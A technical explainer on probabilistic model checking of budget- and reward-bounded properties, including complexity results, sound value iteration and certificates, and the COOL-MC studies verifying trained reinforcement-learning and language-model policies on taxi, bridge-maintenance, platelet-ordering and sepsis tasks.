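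For probability thresholds between 0 and 1, the exact probabilities matter, and calculating them may require counting an enormous number of combinations. For example, suppose a robot passes through thirty rooms, with no choices and no going back. Each room independently contains an obstacle with probability 1/2, and going round the obstacle in room i uses aᵢ units of the budget. The probability of staying within the budget is the number of subsets of a₁, …, a₃₀ whose sum fits the budget, divided by the total number of subsets, 2³⁰, which is more than a billion. If the aᵢ are small, many subsets have the same sum, and they can be counted quickly using a table of budget levels. If the aᵢ are ten-digit numbers, the table is longer than the list of subsets.

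The hardness proofs use counting problems of this kind. Ummels and Baier cite an earlier proof that checking a reward-bounded formula is NP-hard even for Markov chains, so no algorithm is fast on all of them unless P equals NP. Haase and Kiefer show more precisely that the problem is complete for PP, a class that contains all of NP, when the chain has no loops. For chains with loops, they show that it lies in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly only in a very long time.

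MDPs are harder still, because the best action can differ at every budget level. Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the MDP has no loops and EXP-complete in general. The EXP result, which concerns combinations of limits such as "at most 3 units, or between 8 and 10", rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproven assumption. For a single upper limit, *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) gives PSPACE-hardness as the known lower bound.

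A trained agent has a fixed policy, so its check falls on the easier side of this divide. For Markov chains Ummels and Baier give a method that copes well with a large budget as long as no single step costs much. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1. A run that spends 2r units must pass through some state t after spending r, so

P(s to goal, 2r units) = Σ P(s to t, r units) × P(t to goal, r units),

with the sum running over all states t from which the run pays its next unit. Ten such doublings reach a budget of 1,024. (If a step costs more than 1, a chain of single-unit steps can replace it.) The method needs a number for every pair of states, though, and that makes a trillion numbers for a chain with a million states. With a choice of actions the split no longer works, because the best way to spend the first half depends on how the second half will go.

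Searching for a quantile needs one thing more, a budget at which the search can safely stop. Haase and Kiefer supply one. If k is the largest single cost, n the number of states, p the smallest probability in the model and τ the required probability, then every policy stays within

B = k · ⌈ n · ( −ln(1−τ) / pⁿ + 1 ) ⌉

with probability at least τ, provided that every policy reaches the goal eventually. For the door and τ = 0.99 this comes to about 11,000 units, and halving the range again and again would find the true value in at most 14 checks. Filling in the table from the bottom gets to the answer after 5 levels. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and its growth with pⁿ is the reason why the general algorithms are exponential.

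In practice, the model often becomes too large to fit in memory before the budget becomes a problem. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states, which is called state explosion. In Hahn and Hartmanns' example of hosts competing for a line, the model without unfolding has about 2,000 states for four hosts, 45,000 for six, a million for eight and 22.2 million for ten. With ten hosts, all their methods ran out of time or memory. A complete model may be infeasible for an agent that observes a dozen sensors, in which case the usual alternative is to sample runs.

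### Rewards that can be negative

All of these methods depend on a running total that never decreases. Training rewards usually mix bonuses and penalties, and a modeller may want to know how likely the total is to reach some minimum. A run that has fallen below that limit can later climb back above it, so the table has no lowest level to start from and no highest level to stop at. A battery that recharges along the way raises the same difficulty.

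A connection to number theory shows how much harder this makes the problem. In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the last few terms, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The Positivity problem asks whether such a sequence ever drops below zero. For example, if each term is the last term minus the one before it, a sequence starting 1, 1 continues 0, −1, so it drops below zero by the fourth term. But if a sequence stays positive for a billion terms, no general method is known for telling whether it will stay positive forever. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) still listed the problem as open in July 2026, after many decades.

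Piribauer and Baier build MDPs in which the best decisions depend on the accumulated total, so that the optimal values follow a given recurrence. An algorithm that could compare those values with a threshold would also solve the Positivity problem. Their 2020 proof covers conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst runs. The extended version, *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023), adds quantiles and the probability of keeping an accumulated total within a limit. The result leaves open whether such an algorithm exists.

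The proofs require an MDP with real choices, which limits what they imply for an agent that has finished training. Piribauer and Baier stress that the hardness does not come from Markov chains. For a Markov chain, polynomial memory is enough to decide whether the probability of a battery running out exceeds a threshold.

Even so, the answers for chains can be awkward. Suppose that at each step a robot either uses 1 unit or gains 2, with equal probability, and let x be the probability that its charge ever falls below where it started. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise the charge is 2 units higher and has to fall by 3, one unit at a time, so

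x = ½ + ½x³.

The solution is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational. With non-negative costs and rational transition probabilities, the solution is always rational.

Capping the length of a run removes most of the difficulty. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and each reward is a whole number between −10 and 10, the total reward stays between −10,000 and 10,000. A checker can then work backwards from the last step, tracking 20,001 possible totals for each state, a large but finite number.

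### Averages and linear programming

Averages escape most of this. A linear program is the task of making a weighted sum as large or as small as possible under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. The lowest expected energy for opening the door is the largest x with

x ≤ 2 + 0.2x and x ≤ 3 + 0.05x.

The program has one constraint for each action. The first gives x ≤ 2.5 and the second gives x ≤ 3.16, so the answer is 2.5, which is the average cost of always trying the fast action. A larger MDP has one variable for each state and one constraint for each action in each state. Doubling every cost doubles the answer but does not change the size of the program.

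Polynomial algorithms for linear programs have existed for decades, but their number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In November 2026 OpenAI released such an algorithm, found by its AI. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding one among the two big open problems in optimization. For expected rewards, a failure probability of one in a trillion therefore no longer raises the bound on the number of steps needed to find the best policy exactly.

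The new algorithm changes little for an agent with a fixed policy, because the agent's expected cost is the solution of a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination could already solve in strongly polynomial time. It is unclear whether the algorithm will speed up the search for best policies in practice. Ten years earlier, Hahn and Hartmanns judged that linear programming did not scale to large MDPs, so their tool uses value iteration.

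Ummels and Baier write the reward-bounded problem as a linear program with a variable for every state at every budget level. With a budget of a million, a model with 1,000 states gives a program with a billion variables. Because the program grows with the budget, even a strongly polynomial algorithm takes longer when the budget is larger.

### When the iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the right answer in rounds. It usually stops when the last round changed no value by more than a small amount, by default 0.000001 in Hahn and Hartmanns' tool. The result may still be far from the right answer, because many more small changes could have followed.

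Suppose that in each second a patrolling robot finishes its shift with probability 0.0001, collides with someone with probability 0.0001, and otherwise continues. Finishing and colliding are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually collides is 0.5. Value iteration starts its estimate of this probability at 0 and adds a little in each round. If the program stops when the additions fall below 0.000001, it stops after about 23,000 rounds with an estimate of 0.495. It would then wrongly conclude that the robot meets a requirement that the collision probability be at most 0.498. If both per-second probabilities were 0.0000005 instead, the program would stop after the first round and report a collision probability of nearly zero.

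An iteration that starts from 0 always underestimates the probability of harm, which is the worst direction of error for a safety requirement. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) call the classical numerical methods "strictly speaking unsound" in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. To remedy this, their tool Storm offers exact arithmetic with fractions and methods that prevent the iteration from stopping early.

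Two-sided iteration, usually called interval iteration, is such a method. It runs a second sequence that starts from 1 and decreases while the first increases. The true value always lies between them, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough and report a correct bound on its error. For the patrolling robot, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.000001 takes about 65,600 rounds, nearly three times as many as before.

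The upper sequence can get stuck above the true value if the model lets the robot wait indefinitely without penalty. For example, suppose the robot has one try at opening a door, which works with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the lock for good, and it can wait as long as it likes before trying. Waiting leads back to the same state, whose upper value is still 1, so waiting always looks better than trying and the value never drops. The checker has to find such loops first and merge each one into a single state. It then considers only the actions that leave the loop, and the upper value falls to 0.8.

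Reward-bounded properties are less exposed to this problem. If every step uses some of the budget, as in the door example, the table takes a fixed number of calculations, so no stopping rule is needed. If some loops use none of the budget, each budget level needs its own iteration, and the errors add up across levels. To keep the total error below one in a million over 1,000 levels, each level has to be accurate to about one in a billion. Hahn and Hartmanns also use the usual stopping rule to decide when raising the budget further will no longer change the result, and the same objection applies there.

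### Certificates that a small program can check

Model checkers are large programs, and even a sound method can have bugs in its implementation. A certificate lets someone confirm a result without trusting the software that produced it. Certificates work because expected total rewards are the least solution of the Bellman equations when no reward is negative, which Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) prove in a very general form in *J-P*. So if applying the equations once to a set of numbers increases none of them, those numbers are upper bounds on the true values.

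For the fast robot, anyone can confirm that the average is at most 2.6 by calculating 2 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 2.52, which is less than 2.6. The same test on 2.4 gives 2.48, which is more, so 2.4 does not pass as an upper bound. The probability of a collision is also an expected reward, with a reward of 1 for colliding, and so the test applies to the patrolling robot. Putting the wrong answer 0.495 through its equation gives

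0.0001 + 0.9998 × 0.495 = 0.495001,

and the test rejects it. The excess is one in a million, the very amount that the stopping rule ignored. The checker must therefore calculate with exact fractions, because rounding could hide the difference.

Lower bounds need more evidence. A robot that rests on its charger forever uses no energy, but its equation is x = x, which 100 satisfies as well as 0. A certificate for a lower bound must therefore include a proof that the agent does not stay in such a loop. A finite upper bound on the expected number of steps to the goal is one such proof, and the checker can test it as before. For the fast robot, that bound is 1.25 tries, since 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.25.

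A certificate holds one or two numbers per state, and checking it takes a single pass over the model. The checking program can be short enough to verify with a proof assistant. For a reward-bounded property in which every step uses some of the budget, the table of budget levels already serves as a certificate, because each entry follows from entries at lower levels by one line of arithmetic.

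## Exhaustive checks of trained policies on benchmark tasks

The calculations in the last section start from a finished Markov chain or MDP. A trained agent is a neural network, so someone has to build its chain first. In 2022, Gross, Jansen and colleagues released COOL-MC, a tool that builds this chain, and described it in a paper of the same name. Gross and various co-authors have since used COOL-MC on games, grid worlds and small planning problems.

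### From network to Markov chain

COOL-MC needs a model of the task in PRISM's modelling language, a trained network and a formula. It follows the network's actions from the initial state and passes the resulting chain to Storm.

For the robot at the door with 5 units of energy, the full model has six states. If the network always chose the fast try, COOL-MC would find only four: door closed with 5, 3 or 1 units left, and door open. It would never create the state "closed with 2 left", because only a careful try leads there.

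The search also skips states that cannot affect the answer. In a 2026 study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC*, the chain has 27,856 states when checking whether any bridge ever fails, but 5,174 when checking whether any bridge is ever in poor condition, because the search can stop at the first poor bridge.

COOL-MC queries the network for actions without inspecting its weights, so a bigger network takes longer to return each action but doesn't make the chain any bigger. In one of the 2022 experiments, the tool queried a network with four layers of 512 neurons and built a chain of a million states in 3,106 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per state. Methods that translate the network into logical constraints scale much worse with network size. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that this kind of verification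 is NP-hard and that its worst-case complexity grows exponentially with the size of the network.

COOL-MC is limited by the number of states the policy can reach. The million-state chain comes from a task in which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10×10 grid. The MDP has 1,077,628 states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory when checking it on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain has only 29.3 million transitions, few enough for Storm to check. But it still has exactly 100 × 100 × 100 states, one for every combination of positions of the agent and the obstacles, so fixing the policy removed most of the transitions but hardly any states. On a 12×12 grid the chain had almost three million states, and Storm failed to check it.

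A simplified stock market task shrinks much more, from 14,760 states to 130. A heavily reduced version of the Atari game James Bond, with a screen of three rows of six pixels, shrinks only from 172,032 to 159,744. The method removes fewer states when chance, rather than the agent's own choices, determines which states it reaches.

### A taxi and its fuel tank

In the 2022 experiment that most resembles a budget problem, a taxi with a tank of 10 fuel units picks up passengers on a grid and drives them to their destinations. Gross later reused the task under the name "transporter" and gives more of the rules. Every action outside the gas station uses one unit of fuel, and a single job from the starting position uses a full tank, so finishing two jobs takes at least two refuelling stops.

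The training penalty for an ordinary step was 21 points plus the distance to the next pick-up or drop-off point, with no term for fuel. After 60,000 training episodes, the network's best average score over 100 episodes was −1,220, which doesn't show whether the taxi ever ran out of fuel. COOL-MC checked this in about five seconds. The policy can reach 252 of the model's 8,576 states, and under it the taxi runs out of fuel with probability 0 and finishes two jobs with probability 1.

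The 2022 paper also varies the fuel tank, in three ways:

- It puts the trained network into cars with larger or smaller tanks and recomputes both probabilities for each size.
- It distorts the gauge, so that the network reads every level from 6 to 10 as 6. This simulates a smaller tank without retraining.
- It assumes that the fuel sensor cannot tell levels 8, 9 and 10 apart, and allows every action that the network would choose at any of them. The result is an MDP again, from which Storm computes a best and a worst case.

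All of this works with plain PCTL because the state includes the fuel level, and "empty" is just a state to avoid. The modeler has already unfolded the budget by hand before the checker starts. This is a sensible choice for a taxi, because the network can base its actions on the fuel level, and the level can go back up at the gas station. A reward bound could not represent the refill, since it needs a total that never falls.

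The result covers only the gauge reading. A taxi that drove in circles between refuelling stops and burned 200 units on two jobs would get the same results, 0 and 1. To limit total consumption, the modeller has to count every unit burned in a separate reward structure and bound that count. This would have taken little computation, because with a limit of 100 units, a chain of 252 states unfolds to at most 25,453 states, far below the million that Storm handled on the same laptop.

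### A maintenance budget

The *COOL-MC* study of bridges has another example of such a budget. Its agent maintains three bridges for 20 years and gets 10 units of money every four years. Minor maintenance of a bridge costs 1 unit, major maintenance 2 and a replacement 4, and unspent money lapses. Gross made up part of the deterioration rates, so the results apply to the agent and not to real bridges.

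The trained policy lets a bridge fail with probability 0.0355, although the full model of 156,579 states contains a policy that never does. The trained policy uses up its budget with a probability of only about one in a million. With 9 units instead of 10, this probability rises to two in a million, and with 11 it falls to 0.5 in a million. These low probabilities look more like a fault than a strength because bridges fail while there is money left, though they would be excellent if the only aim were to stay within a spending limit.

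The study interprets the low figure as a sign of conservative spending. That may well be right, but the figure could also reflect how the simulator handles attempts to overspend. The model does not allow an action that costs more than the remaining budget. If the network picks one anyway, the simulator replaces it with the first allowed action in alphabetical order, here doing no maintenance on any bridge. An attempt to overspend would then appear as a year without maintenance, and the query about an empty budget would not detect it. Counting these replacements would settle this.

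### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then draws one. The original COOL-MC handled such a policy by always taking its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep every action with a probability above zero and weight the transitions accordingly:

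P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. If a policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads from A to B with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06 to the step from A to B.

They compared both versions with a check of the model without any policy. The tasks were the grid with two obstacles and reduced versions of two Atari games, Crazy Climber and Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road.

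| Property | Most likely action only | All actions | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Freeway: step back after entering the road | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
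| Obstacles: collide in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

In every row, the chain with all actions has as many states as the model without a policy. Networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every action stays possible in every state and the policy can reach every state the model can. The method therefore loses its main attraction, the saving in states, but it still weights the transitions correctly.

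Both numbers in the Crazy Climber row are correct, but they are for different agents: one always takes its most probable action, and the other sometimes takes a different one. A developer should check the version that will run. The second agent may still play well, even though its collision probability is 1.0. In training, the agent climbed about 76 levels per episode on average. In a game that never ends, an agent with even a one-in-a-million chance of colliding at each step will eventually collide with probability 1, although it gets through the first 1,000 steps in 99.9% of games.

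For policies that choose at random, a question without a time limit often has a trivial answer. The obstacle task has a limit of 100 steps, and its result, 0.84, distinguishes the agent from the worst possible one.

An average over an unlimited run can also hide early failures. For the 10×10 grid, the 2022 paper reports that the agent takes 471 steps on average before it hits an obstacle. If the risk were the same at every step, about one run in ten would hit an obstacle within the first 50 steps.

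### Language models as policies

COOL-MC only needs a policy to give an action for each state, so the policy can also be a large language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned each state into a short prompt that described the task, gave the current values and asked for the name of one action. A parser read the answer and substituted a default action if the answer was invalid. Fixed random seeds made the model give the same answer to the same prompt.

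They tested five small open models that run on an ordinary computer:

- In a reduced taxi task, the model only had to reach the gas station before the tank was empty. Three of the five models ran out of fuel with probability 1 and two with probability 0. One of those two, DeepSeek-R1, gave two invalid answers in a chain of only six states, so the default action deserves some of the credit.
- Frozen Lake is a 4×4 grid of slippery ice with holes, on which the agent moves as intended only a third of the time. Four models fell into the water with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98. A network trained by reinforcement learning fell in with probability 0.18.
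- In the stock market, Llama 3.2 went bankrupt with probability 0.15 and three models with probability 0. DeepSeek-R1 did not finish within five hours.

A policy that keeps trying to cross the lake can hardly do better than 0.18. Gross later computed that no policy reaches the far side with a probability above 0.822.

The fifth model on the lake, Mistral, never fell in, which makes it the safest policy in the comparison, ahead of the trained network. But its agent can never reach the goal, because its chain has only four states and the shortest path from start to goal passes through seven squares. Gross and colleagues checked only for falling in, and an agent that stays near the start does perfectly on that check. The stock market results have the same problem, since a trader who never buys cannot go bankrupt.

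With language models, the time per query does matter. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of the five, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It took 15,276 seconds to get through the 17 states of the lake, about 15 minutes each. At that rate, checking the million states of the obstacle grid would take 28 years.

Gross avoided this in November 2026 by having language models write the policy once, as the weights of a small network. Such a network can express a rule exactly. With relu(z) for the larger of z and 0, the expression

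relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

is 1 if the fuel level is a whole number of at least 4, and 0 if it is lower. A further neuron can combine several conditions of this kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for the lake, the transporter and the stock market, three times each. In all 18 runs the first version already achieved the highest possible probability: 0.822 for crossing the lake, and 1 both for finishing two transport jobs and for turning a capital of 5 into 50.

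These results differ greatly from those of a year earlier, but the two studies are not directly comparable. The newer models are far larger, and they received the complete PRISM model and could plan in advance, while the older ones received a short prompt for one state at a time.

The guarantee covers only the specified property. Gross gave a third job to the six transporter networks written for two jobs. Four finished it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed these failures because they happen in states that come after its goal.

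A stricter requirement concerns the fuel reserve. Until both jobs are done, the taxi must never have a passenger on board with less than 4 units in the tank:

P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ]

Four of the six networks met this requirement even though they were not written to meet it, and the other two met it with probability 0. When the language models received the requirement in advance, all six runs produced a network that met it.

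### What kinds of property the studies check

The main result tables of these five studies contain 24 properties, counting a property once when a study checks it at several grid sizes or on several policies. An asterisk marks tasks whose state includes a running total of fuel or money.

| Study | Unbounded | Step-bounded | Expected reward | Reward-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COOL-MC*, 2022 | falls into water; fuel empty\*; two jobs done\*; market loss\* | blackout of a power grid (1,000 steps); James Bond ends (15); Crazy Climber ends (15) | steps until a collision | none |
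| Gross and Spieker | crosses road; steps back; collides | collides (under 100 steps) | none | none |
| Gross and colleagues | fuel empty\*; falls into water; bankrupt\* | none | none | none |
| *COOL-MC*, bridges | bridge fails\*; critical\*; poor\*; budget empty\* | none | none | none |
| Gross | crosses lake; two jobs\*; three jobs\*; capital of 50\*; fuel reserve\* | none | none | none |

Of the 24 properties, 19 are unbounded, four are step-bounded and one is an expected-reward property. None is truly reward-bounded. Thirteen involve fuel or money, but always as part of the state.

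Storm accepts reward bounds directly, so the software is not the obstacle. Volk and colleagues used these bounds on their orchard game to compute the best probability of winning within k rounds, for every k from 0 to 40. Each round takes two steps in their model, a throw and a move, and only the throw counts toward the bound. However, they computed this for the best possible play, not for a trained agent.

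A more likely reason is that the agent in these tasks is supposed to watch its fuel or money, so the quantity has to be in the state anyway. The missing operator would matter more for quantities the agent does not observe, such as wear, noise or electricity. It would also give the probabilities for all budgets up to a limit in one pass, whereas the bridge study built a new chain for each of its three budgets.

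Gross wrote or co-wrote all five studies, so the count covers one line of research, not the whole field. Most of the results also come from a single training run per task. The studies show that exhaustive checks work on tasks of this size, but they provide little evidence of how often trained agents in general would pass.

### Single decisions and whole runs

Most tools for verifying neural networks are narrower and check only one decision at a time. The user specifies a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the tool determines whether any input in the region leads to an unsafe output. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose network must never choose "forward", whatever the noise in its distance sensors. The check doesn't need a model of the environment, and it covers continuous sensor readings, which COOL-MC cannot handle because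 it has to list every state.

A check of this kind cannot settle a question about a budget, because no single action breaks the budget. At the door, a fast try and a careful try are both acceptable. Which is better depends on the energy left and on what can happen afterwards, and this information is in the environment, not the network. An engineer could give the tool a list of correct actions, such as "with 3 units left, be careful", but to write that list, somebody must already have solved the problem for whole runs.

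Even with a correct list, the share of correct decisions can understate or overstate how well a network performs. Two of the transporter networks in Gross's study chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still finished both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes didn't affect whether the jobs were finished. The network mentioned earlier, which agreed with the list in 98.4% of states, met the fuel-reserve requirement with probability 0.

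Checks of single decisions can still be used to bound the probability of failure. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) studies networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. It divides the possible situations into cells and uses a network verifier to find out which advice the network can give in each cell. It then computes the highest probability of a near mid-air collision if the aircraft may follow any of that advice. The result is an upper bound, and its tightness depends on how fine the cells are.

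In the survey's table of verification tools, only three entries reason about more than one step, and COOL-MC is not among them. Tools for single decisions have a common file format and an international competition, and the survey compares their running times, but it has no such comparison for tools that check whole runs. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. A benchmark for whole runs needs a model of the environment, a starting point and a time horizon, in addition to the network and region of inputs that make up a benchmark for single decisions, and research groups do not agree on what kind of model to use.

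Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, made almost the opposite choices from COOL-MC. Their agents can have memory, and their states are continuous. The environment has a set of possible outcomes without probabilities, and the requirement must hold for all of them. They proved in about ten seconds that one network keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a simulated moon landing, they checked whether the craft's tilt stays within a limit after a given number of steps. Checking ten steps, a small part of a landing, took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method. In a task with several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

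A modeller could add fuel to such a system as another continuous variable and try to prove that it never runs out, but the result would be only a yes or no for the worst case. If a gust of wind that almost never happens could empty the tank, the answer would be no, and the engineer could not learn from this method that the tank is sufficient in 99.9% of landings.

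## Two medical case studies: ordering platelets and treating sepsis

In early 2026, Gross applied COOL-MC to two medical tasks, treating sepsis and ordering blood platelets. The numbers in both models come largely from real records. Both models are small enough for Storm to compute the best possible policy, which can then be compared with each trained network's policy.

### The blood bank

Platelets are the blood cells that stop bleeding. They come from volunteer donors and keep for only about five days. A blood bank that orders too many throws some away, and one that orders too few may have none left for a patient who is bleeding.

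Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk treated this ordering problem as an MDP in *Blood Platelet Production*. In March 2026 Gross adapted their work in a study also titled *COOL-MC*. Its figures come from a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, where hospitals need about 144 pools a week. (A pool is a bag of platelets from several donors.) One unit in the model stands for four pools, so demand averages 36 units a week, including 8 on Wednesday, the busiest day, and 1.75 on Saturday. Actual demand varies randomly around these averages. Haijema and colleagues distinguished patients who need young platelets from those who can take any, while Gross's version gives everyone the oldest platelets first.

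Each day has two steps. In the first, the policy places an order, and the order plus the stock may not exceed 30 units. In the second, the hospitals take what they need, the bank discards units at the end of their shelf life, and the order arrives for the next morning. Because the policy cannot order at weekends, Saturday morning's stock has to last through Monday, and total demand over those three days averages 11.5 units.

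The training penalty is 5 points for each unit hospitals need but do not get, and 1 point for each unit that expires. Gross trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons for 25,000 runs of up to 200 steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm.

The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy can reach only 5,209 of them. The stock depends largely on the agent's own choices, unlike the positions on the obstacle grid, so most combinations of fresh and old platelets never occur under a given ordering policy.

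### What the training score leaves out

The best average score during training was −47.13 per run. A run of 200 steps covers 100 days, in which hospitals need about 514 units. A blood bank would want to know whether units expired or patients went without, but it can't tell from the score. A penalty of 47 points could mean that 47 units expired and no patient went without, or that nothing expired and hospitals were short of more than 9 units (about 38 pools).

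Model checking gave separate figures for the two risks:

| Within 100 days | Trained policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| The stock is empty at some point | 2.9% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| The stock is full at some point | 1.05% | 0 |
| The stock becomes empty without ever having been below 5 units | 1.5% | not reported |

A stockout probability of 2.9% barely affects the average score. If the stock is empty on a Monday morning, hospitals go without 6.5 units on average, which carries a penalty of 32.5 points. Multiplied by 2.9%, that is less than one point. A policy that avoided these stockouts altogether would score about −46 instead of −47, and a developer could easily mistake the difference for noise.

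The score and the check may not describe exactly the same behaviour. The score of −47.13 comes from the best stretch of training, when the network was still changing and PPO normally picks actions at random, whereas the check uses one fixed action per state. Storm could have computed the finished policy's exact average penalty from the same chain.

The 200 steps cover 100 days, not 200. If the risk stays constant, 2.9% in 100 days amounts to about 10% in a year. The policy meets Gross's example requirement, a stockout probability of at most 5% within 200 steps, but at that constant risk the probability would exceed 5% in less than six months. Gross also computed the risk for periods of up to 400 steps, and it kept growing by about 11% on average for every 25 further steps.

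The figure of 3 in 10 billion comes from a policy that aims only to avoid an empty stock and may waste a great many platelets. The zero for a full stock may come from a different policy, since a bank can avoid a full stock by ordering very little. The gap between 3 in 10 billion and the network's 2.9% proves that random demand did not make the 2.9% unavoidable, but it does not show whether a sensible compromise between waste and shortage could do much better. Haijema, van Dijk and colleagues (2009) found in *Blood platelet production with breaks* that a simple rule, ordering up to a set level, is nearly optimal even around holidays and keeps both waste and shortages below 1%. Their percentages do not measure the chance of ever running out, so they are not comparable with the 2.9%, but running that rule on Gross's model would give a fairer comparison for the network than the theoretical best.

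### When the stock counts as empty

The model updates the stock once a day, after the hospitals have taken their platelets and the new order has arrived. Suppose hospitals need 12 units on a Wednesday and the bank has 7. The bank is five units short, but if the policy ordered anything that day, the stock in the model is not empty. The 2.9% therefore mainly covers weekends, when no orders arrive.

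A bad policy could exploit this by ordering one unit a day from Monday to Thursday and filling the stock to 29 on Friday. Friday's order would expire on Wednesday evening, so hospitals would run short of platelets on most Thursdays and Fridays, yet the stock would almost never count as empty. The training penalty includes every missing unit, so the score is the more complete measure of shortages.

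The chance of a full stock is a similarly weak measure of waste, because platelets can expire at much lower stock levels. Stock and order together cannot exceed 30, so the stock can normally reach 30 only on a weekday without any demand.

For warnings before a stockout, Gross used the until operator:

P=? [ stock≥5 U≤200 empty ]

The result is 0.015, and Gross concludes that about half of all stockouts come without a low-stock warning, leaving staff no time to react. Half is a minimum, because the formula requires at least 5 units on every earlier day. A run that dipped to 4 units in the second week, recovered, and suddenly ran out in the twelfth does not count as a stockout without warning. The warning level of 5 units is also low for Sundays. The bank cannot order that day, and hospitals need 5 units or more on nearly a quarter of Sundays.

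Gross then disabled the network's inputs one at a time and repeated the check. Without the number of units that have five days left, the stockout probability rises more than elevenfold, to about a third. Without the day of the week, it falls slightly. The network apparently makes little use of the weekday, although Friday's order has to last longest, and this may be why the stock runs out. Separate queries for Sunday and Monday would show how many of the stockouts happen at weekends. Disabling the pending order changes nothing, because the previous order has already arrived whenever the network chooses a new one.

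In another test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The stockout probability stayed almost the same, at 2.87%. Gross infers that the network orders 14 units only when it has plenty in stock. But on a weekday an order of 6 prevents an empty stock just as well as an order of 14, so this test would miss many of the shortages that smaller orders might cause.

### Expected times and a limit on waste

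Some queries in the study ask for a time. The query T=? [ F order14 ] returns the expected number of steps until the policy first orders 14 units. This is an expected-reward property with a reward of 1 for every step. PRISM's documentation has the same kind of query in the form

R{"time"}=? [ F q=1 ]

where q becomes 1 when the action in question occurs.

Most order sizes come up fairly soon, but an order of 19 units takes about 400 million steps on average, or more than 500,000 years, and seven order sizes have an expected time of infinity. Gross interprets infinity as "never". However, PRISM returns infinity whenever there is any chance that the order is never placed, so querying the probability that it is ever placed would give safer evidence.

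All the properties in the study are probabilities with or without a step limit, or averages like these. None limits an accumulated quantity. As an illustration of what such a query could add, a blood bank might ask how likely it is that at most 40 units expire in 100 days:

P=? [ F waste≤40 day100 ]

This question does not come from the study, and the limit of 40 is made up. The model's existing penalties could not be used to count expired units, because each penalty is the expected waste in a state. If a day is equally likely to end with zero or four expired units, the model records two in both cases. Adding up these averages gives the right mean but greatly understates how much the total varies. The modeller would have to count the units that actually expire and have the model keep track of the day.

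The calculation would be small, with 41 possible totals for each of the 5,209 states, or about 214,000 numbers per step. Also counting missing units would remove the problem with the definition of "empty", because P=? [ F missing≤0 day100 ] is the probability that hospitals get everything they need for 100 days.

Gross notes that the platelet study's demand figures and penalties come from one Dutch region and may not suit another, and that larger stocks or finer age classes could make even the reduced chain too big. The model also cuts off daily demand at 20 units. Under the model's demand formula, Wednesday demand would exceed 20 about once in 10,000 weeks, so the cutoff hardly affects the 2.9% figure. But the formula doesn't account for a major accident that sends many patients to hospital at once, or for a delivery van that breaks down. The 3 in 10 billion figure assumes that neither happens.

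### Sepsis treatment as a Markov decision process

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is involved in about one in five deaths worldwide. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built ICU-Sepsis, an MDP of sepsis treatment, from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on a realistic problem.

They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and grouped the blocks into about 700 states, based on similarity across 47 features such as age, blood pressure and earlier doses. Each action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which gives 25 possible treatments. The transition probabilities are proportions. If doctors gave a certain treatment 100 times in one state and the patient then moved to a particular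 other state 30 times, the probability of that transition is 0.3.

If the records contain 20 or fewer cases of a treatment in some state, the model replaces its effect with the average effect of the more common treatments there. A treatment so dangerous that doctors almost never gave it is therefore modeled as no more harmful than the average common treatment, which makes bad choices look less harmful than they are. In the model, an agent that chooses treatments at random keeps 78% of patients alive, the same as the estimate for the doctors, and the best possible policy reaches 88%.

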